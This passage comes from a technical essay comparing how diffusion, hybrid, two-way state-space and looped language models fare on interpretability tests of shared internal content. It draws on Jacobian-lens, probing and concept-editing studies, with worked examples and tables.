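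Gurnee and colleagues tried versions of the lens that used only the same position or only later ones, and got broadly similar results. An encoder would allow a third version, for earlier positions. If all three gave the same directions, the encoder would represent a concept the same way whether it affected earlier, later or the same position. Researchers could then read the lens at every position in a sentence to test directly whether all positions share the same content, which full attention does not guarantee.

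## Designs between the three: diffusion, hybrid, two-way and looped models

Many networks combine parts of encoders, causal decoders and state-space models. Engineers usually do this to save computation or improve accuracy, but each combination also changes which of the six tests a network passes. Diffusion language models, for example, use an encoder's full attention to generate text. Hybrids keep a key-value cache in some layers and a recurrent state in the others.

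### Diffusion: rereading a draft

A masked diffusion language model starts with a text whose words are all blank and fills them in over many passes. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion, are two well-known examples from 2025.

In one denoising step, the network reads the partly filled text with full attention and predicts a token for every blank at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability and leaves the other blanks for later steps. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used 100 such steps, which would fill in four tokens per step for a 400-token text.

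Suppose the draft is "The … by the … flooded". For the first blank, the network might give "house" a probability of 0.3 and "bank" 0.2, and for the second it might give "river" 0.6. It fills in "river", and the next pass starts from "The … by the river flooded". Now "bank" may be more probable than "house". A later word has influenced the choice of an earlier one, which cannot happen when a causal decoder generates text from left to right.

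Unlike an ordinary encoder, a diffusion model has re-entry and content-dependent selection. The last layer's output returns to the first layer as words, and the current draft determines which blank the network fills next. The loop also carries more information than a decoder's, since four tokens can hold four times as much as one.

Diffusion models like LLaDA are weak on continuity. A decoder keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, but these models recompute all their vectors in every pass and carry over only the draft text. Like encoders, they also have no bottleneck.

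If later passes build on earlier ones, the network's vectors should contain more information about its final answer with each pass. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict from LLaDA's and Dream's vectors whether the finished answer would be correct. On school mathematics problems, the best classifiers scored about 0.7 in the first pass and 0.8 in the last, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the task was to write data in a fixed format, they scored almost 0.8 from the start and improved very little.

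This fits the idea that the network reuses intermediate results when it has to reason. But by the last pass most of the answer is already in the draft, so the classifiers may partly be detecting what the network has written. Chiu and Liu also cite earlier work in which correct answers appeared partway through and then disappeared.

### Clues from both sides of a blank

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) compared small diffusion models with causal decoders that differed only in the mask and the training task. The models read 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. To predict a token, they had to find the matching position in the other copy and take the token from there, a skill called induction. The score was how much the log-probability of the correct token rose compared with text without repetition.

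With two layers, the diffusion models scored 4.13 when the matching place came earlier in the text and 4.07 when it came later. A score of 4.13 means that repetition made the correct token about 62 times as likely. When the researchers hid the nearest tokens to the right of the blank, the diffusion models scored only 2.23, less than the decoders' 3.46. The diffusion models scored 4.39 when the tokens on both sides were visible, so their advantage comes from having access to both sides at once.

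In the network's first layer, one attention head brings in the token before the blank and another brings in the token after it. Heads in the second layer use these two tokens to find the matching place. When the input contained two places that each matched on only one side, the network gave the two candidate tokens nearly equal probability. Switching off one of the first-layer heads shifted the choice towards the candidate supported by the other head.

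Catruna and Radoi also found a small piece of common content. Their networks received no signal about how much of the text was still blank, but after the first attention layer, a linear formula could recover the share of blanks in the whole text from the vector at a single position. Changing that part of the vector changed how certain the network's predictions were. This fact about the whole text is therefore available at individual positions, though it is only a single number and each position computes it separately.

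A token that all positions attend to could in principle share much more. In causal decoders, the first token usually receives much of the attention, but it can't serve as a workspace because it can't attend to later tokens.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* that the tokens that attract the most attention in LLaDA and Dream change from layer to layer and from pass to pass. In one example, the first layer's focus moved from around position 17 to 34 and later to 46. These tokens can read the whole text, so they could collect information from it and pass it on. However, most were punctuation and other formatting marks, which Dai and colleagues think do more to organise the text than to carry its meaning.

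In the same study, relevant documents raised the two diffusion models' scores on knowledge questions by about 19.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for two decoders. The diffusion models started from lower scores and were trained differently, so the attention pattern may not be the reason for their larger gain.

### Writing in blocks

Most large diffusion models now write in blocks, according to Wang, He and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (autoregressive models, such as causal decoders, write one token at a time). A block is typically 4 to 32 tokens long. The network finishes one block by diffusion before it starts the next, and each position can read its own block and all earlier ones. Finished blocks no longer change, so the network can cache their keys and values.

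Blocks restore some continuity but lose most of the extra joint access. Four tokens form six pairs, which gives 24 combinations of a pair and a position that might read it. A causal mask allows 10 of these. Two blocks of two tokens allow 14, because both positions in the first block can read one pair and both positions in the second can read all six. In longer texts the difference almost disappears. With 2,048 tokens in blocks of 32, 34.1 per cent of the combinations are allowed, compared with 33.3 per cent under a causal mask.

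Smaller blocks also reduce the computation needed for training. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and calculated how much computation each design needed to predict text as well as a causal decoder. Some versions used a single network, and others had one part for the finished text and another for the current block.

| Design | Computation, single network | Computation, two parts |
|---|---|---|
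| Whole text at once | 12.8 times a decoder's | not tested |
| Blocks of 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

An earlier, widely quoted estimate was 16 times. Part of that gap came from the scoring, which treated diffusion models as if they filled in blanks in random order. In practice they first fill in the blanks they can predict with the most confidence, and scoring the same networks that way lowered the figure from 17.8 to 12.8. The rest of the gap is real, and it shrinks as the model gets closer to writing left to right. That may only mean that text is easier to predict in this order, not that full attention is worse at sharing contents.

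Vicentino's comparison was much smaller, with one network of each kind trained on the same children's stories. Almost all of the decoder's stories (99.8 per cent) began with the same word, and only 3.3 per cent had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's stories. This may be because the diffusion model can write the middle of a story before the beginning. But it also had about a third more parameters, and the two models used different settings for choosing words.

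### Hybrids: a growing cache beside fixed states

Hybrids, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, alternate between attention layers and recurrent layers. In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that combines Mamba-2's decay with the delta rule.

Cumulus' *Day-0 Support for the Qwen3.5 Family*, a post by a company that runs such models, describes the update step by step. The layer first shrinks its old state and then applies the delta rule to what remains. Suppose the greenhouse temperature is stored as 8, the layer keeps 90 per cent of its state, and a new reading of 4 arrives. With half of the correction applied, the result is

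0.9 × 8 = 7.2

7.2 + 0.5 × (4 − 7.2) = 5.6

The input still sets both the 90 per cent and the half.

A hybrid gains exact joint access over a pure state-space model, because its attention layers can look up any two earlier tokens. It loses the tight bottleneck, because its cache doesn't have to drop old entries to make room for new ones. Unlike a causal decoder, it has a store that it revises in place, which gives it stronger continuity.

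*Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid as having two forms of memory, an exact one in the attention layers and a fading one in the recurrent layers. Counting by the wiring would give far more than two separate stores, because each attention layer reads only its own cache and each recurrent layer only its own state. The contents of all these stores can be combined in the residual stream. For example, if an attention layer retrieves this morning's exact temperature and a recurrent layer supplies the general trend, the next feedforward step could use both.

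Some evidence suggests that the rest of the network can use either source. Chattopadhyay and colleagues turned trained transformers into hybrids by replacing half of their attention layers with recurrent ones. The conversion used less than 0.5 per cent as much text as the original training. Their 32-billion-parameter hybrid performed within about 1 per cent of the same transformer with similar extra training. Recurrent layers can evidently do much of what attention layers do, which makes a single store with two kinds of storage more plausible.

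The two memories are not interchangeable, however. When the researchers replaced the recurrent layers with attention to a window of recent tokens, the models did at least 5.5 per cent worse on long texts, even though the window used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) similarly reports that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat a version with windows on seven of nine benchmarks, and a version with full-length causal attention in every layer on eight. The paper cautions that these results do not show which component is responsible.

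A direct test would be to remove a concept from the cache and check whether the recurrent states still supply it. If they did, the model might have two copies of the same content, like the duplicated fear that Schechter considers in split-brain patients.

### A standard transformer that is mostly recurrent

The Jacobian-lens studies of open models rely heavily on Qwen3.6-27B. Nanda used it to check Anthropic's findings, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) uses it as the standard transformer, although the model is a hybrid with mostly recurrent layers.

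Qwen's model card, reproduced in Mirai Labs' *Mirai's Qwen3.6-27B Medium Quantization* (2026), lists 64 layers in 16 groups. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, which makes 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), another Jacobian-lens study of this model, gives the same layout. Alibaba Cloud's release announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, calls the model "dense", which means only that it does not route tokens to different groups of parameters.

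The dimensions on the model card show how its memory is divided. Each recurrent layer has 48 heads with 128 × 128 numbers each, so the 48 layers together hold about 37.7 million. The attention layers add 32,768 numbers to the cache for every token. The cache therefore overtakes the recurrent states after

37,748,736 / 32,768 = 1,152 tokens

At the model's normal maximum of 262,144 tokens, it is more than 200 times as large.

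But size is a poor guide to importance. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), removing the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 multiplies its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The model has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers and is useless without either, so the figures show only that the recurrent layers are essential.

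The mix-up matters little for the study of looped transformers, because Wang and Reid wanted a model that runs each layer once, and Qwen does. Qwen's recurrence runs from token to token within a layer.

The hybrid design matters more for the comparison between decoders and state-space models. Nanda's replication shows that Anthropic's core findings hold in a network where three-quarters of the layers are recurrent, rather than in a second ordinary transformer. This is arguably more interesting, because it means a J-space doesn't require attention in every layer. Qwen's sharp switch between two blended countries also comes from a hybrid. Pythia, the only ordinary open transformer in that comparison, switched much more gradually.

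The lens may also have missed part of what Qwen holds. Researchers applied it to the residual stream, but in Mamba models the recurrent state contained many concepts that were not readable in the residual stream. If the same is true of Qwen, its poor results on some tests may be due more to where the researchers looked than to the model itself.

### Two-way state-space models

An attention layer can easily be made two-way by removing its mask, but a recurrent layer has no mask to remove. It reads tokens in order, so its state after the third token can't contain the fourth. This limitation remains in *dQwen3.5* (2026), which converts Qwen3.5 into a diffusion model. The converted model's attention layers use full attention, but its recurrent layers still run only from left to right.

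Two-way state-space models such as Vision Mamba, designed for images, and Hydra add a second state that runs from the end of the input to the beginning. Suppose both states keep half of their old content and add the new input. With the inputs 8, 0 and 4, this gives

| Position | Input | Forward state | Backward state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

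Vision Mamba scales the two readouts with the same gate and adds them. Simple addition counts the current input twice, so the 17 at position 1 is made up of 8 from each state and 1 from the last input. Hydra avoids this by giving the current input a separate weight.

The middle position now receives 4 from the 8 before it and 2 from the 4 after it. A forward state alone could combine those two inputs only at position 3. Two-way models therefore regain joint access at every position, to the extent that two fixed-size states can preserve the contents.

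The drawback is that this design needs a second state. Within a layer, the two states never update each other, and the network combines only what it reads from them. A later layer can pass the combined result in both directions, but it again uses two separate states.

Two-way models also lose continuity across inputs. The backward state starts at the end of the input, so adding a word can change it at every earlier position. If the greenhouse's afternoon records arrive after the morning's, a one-way model can continue from its last state, but a two-way model has to run its backward state through the whole day again.

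### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within one pass. A result that forms too late for the layers that need it, such as "Washington" in the Space Needle question, can therefore reach them in the next loop. This adds re-entry without requiring written output. Looping doesn't change joint access or common content, because the mask remains and each position still has its own vectors.

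Wang and Reid examined two looped models with the Jacobian lens, treating each repetition of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Its designers trained it to produce a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that repeats a variable number of times (16 in these experiments), and two closing layers. Its designers trained only the final output to give a usable prediction, but the core receives the encoded input again at every repetition.

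**Ouro** appears to rebuild its contents in each loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the lens showed words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second onwards. But the concept changed form between loops. When Wang and Reid used the lens's average effects to project a vector across the boundary, its "Italy" component fell to about a tenth of its expected strength, while the vector as a whole kept 27 to 46 per cent. They infer that each loop turns its conclusions into something close to output words, which the next loop converts back into concepts.

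Later loops can also undo an edit. Replacing one concept with another changed the answer as intended in 38 per cent of trials when the researchers maintained the edit in loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21 per cent when they edited loop 2 alone. When editing loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of loop 2 and 44th at the end of loop 4, by which point the original answer had returned to first.

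The rebuilding has limits. Removing a single concept in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing ten lens directions left only 6. Removing ten random directions, even in all the edited loops, left 37. A loop can apparently restore one missing concept, but it depends on much of the rest of what the previous loop passed on, so there is more continuity between loops than the failed projection of "Italy" suggests.

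**Huginn** does not appear to have a lasting store, although an answer can stay readable in it for many repetitions. When a prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third repetition and stayed readable until the sixteenth. Wang and Reid tested whether the core was holding this content by replacing the input it receives at each repetition with that of a different prompt. In all 30 trials, the model gave the new prompt's answer, even when the switch came as late as repetition 12, and the old answer faded within about two repetitions.

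Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its contents from the input, and without this they would quickly fade. Wang and Reid also weakened the input, which ruined the output, but a network trained with its input always present might fail without it for many reasons. Switching prompts gives better evidence because both prompts are normal inputs.

Edits to Huginn had an equally short reach. Editing only the last stretch of repetitions changed 25 of 192 answers as intended, as many as editing three stretches. Editing only the second-to-last stretch changed 5. This may be partly due to the lens, whose directions are reliable only within about two repetitions of the point the researchers fitted them for.

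The three models did well on different tests:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for a concept the model was about to name enters its top five answers | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Injected, unrelated concept becomes its top answer | none | 31% | 0 of 97 |
| Replacing an intermediate concept changes the answer as intended | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Width of the switch between two blended countries | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
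| Words from a list readable at once | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

When the researchers swapped a concept Huginn had computed itself for another, it named the replacement almost every time, but none of the 97 concepts they injected reached its top 100 answers. Huginn's vectors are fairly close to output words at every depth, so the swap may have done little more than replace the word it was about to output. The injection test, which Huginn failed, is a harder test of whether the rest of the network can use whatever enters the store.

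Wang and Reid suggest that a model can report injected content only if its training makes every loop produce a readable prediction, as Ouro's did. This explanation fits the results but has little support so far, because Ouro is the only one of the three models trained this way. Huginn's low score on intermediate concepts is also hard to interpret, because it answered only 44 per cent of those questions correctly before any edits.

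Neither looped model switched between countries as sharply as Qwen, so repeating layers does not produce ignition by itself. Further training may matter more, since a version of Ouro trained for reasoning had a width of 0.20. Reading the same vectors in a different way raised the word counts to 2.0, 4.9 and 3.6, so the counts depend heavily on the method. To find out what looping itself contributes, researchers would have to train matched models that differ only in what passes from one loop to the next.
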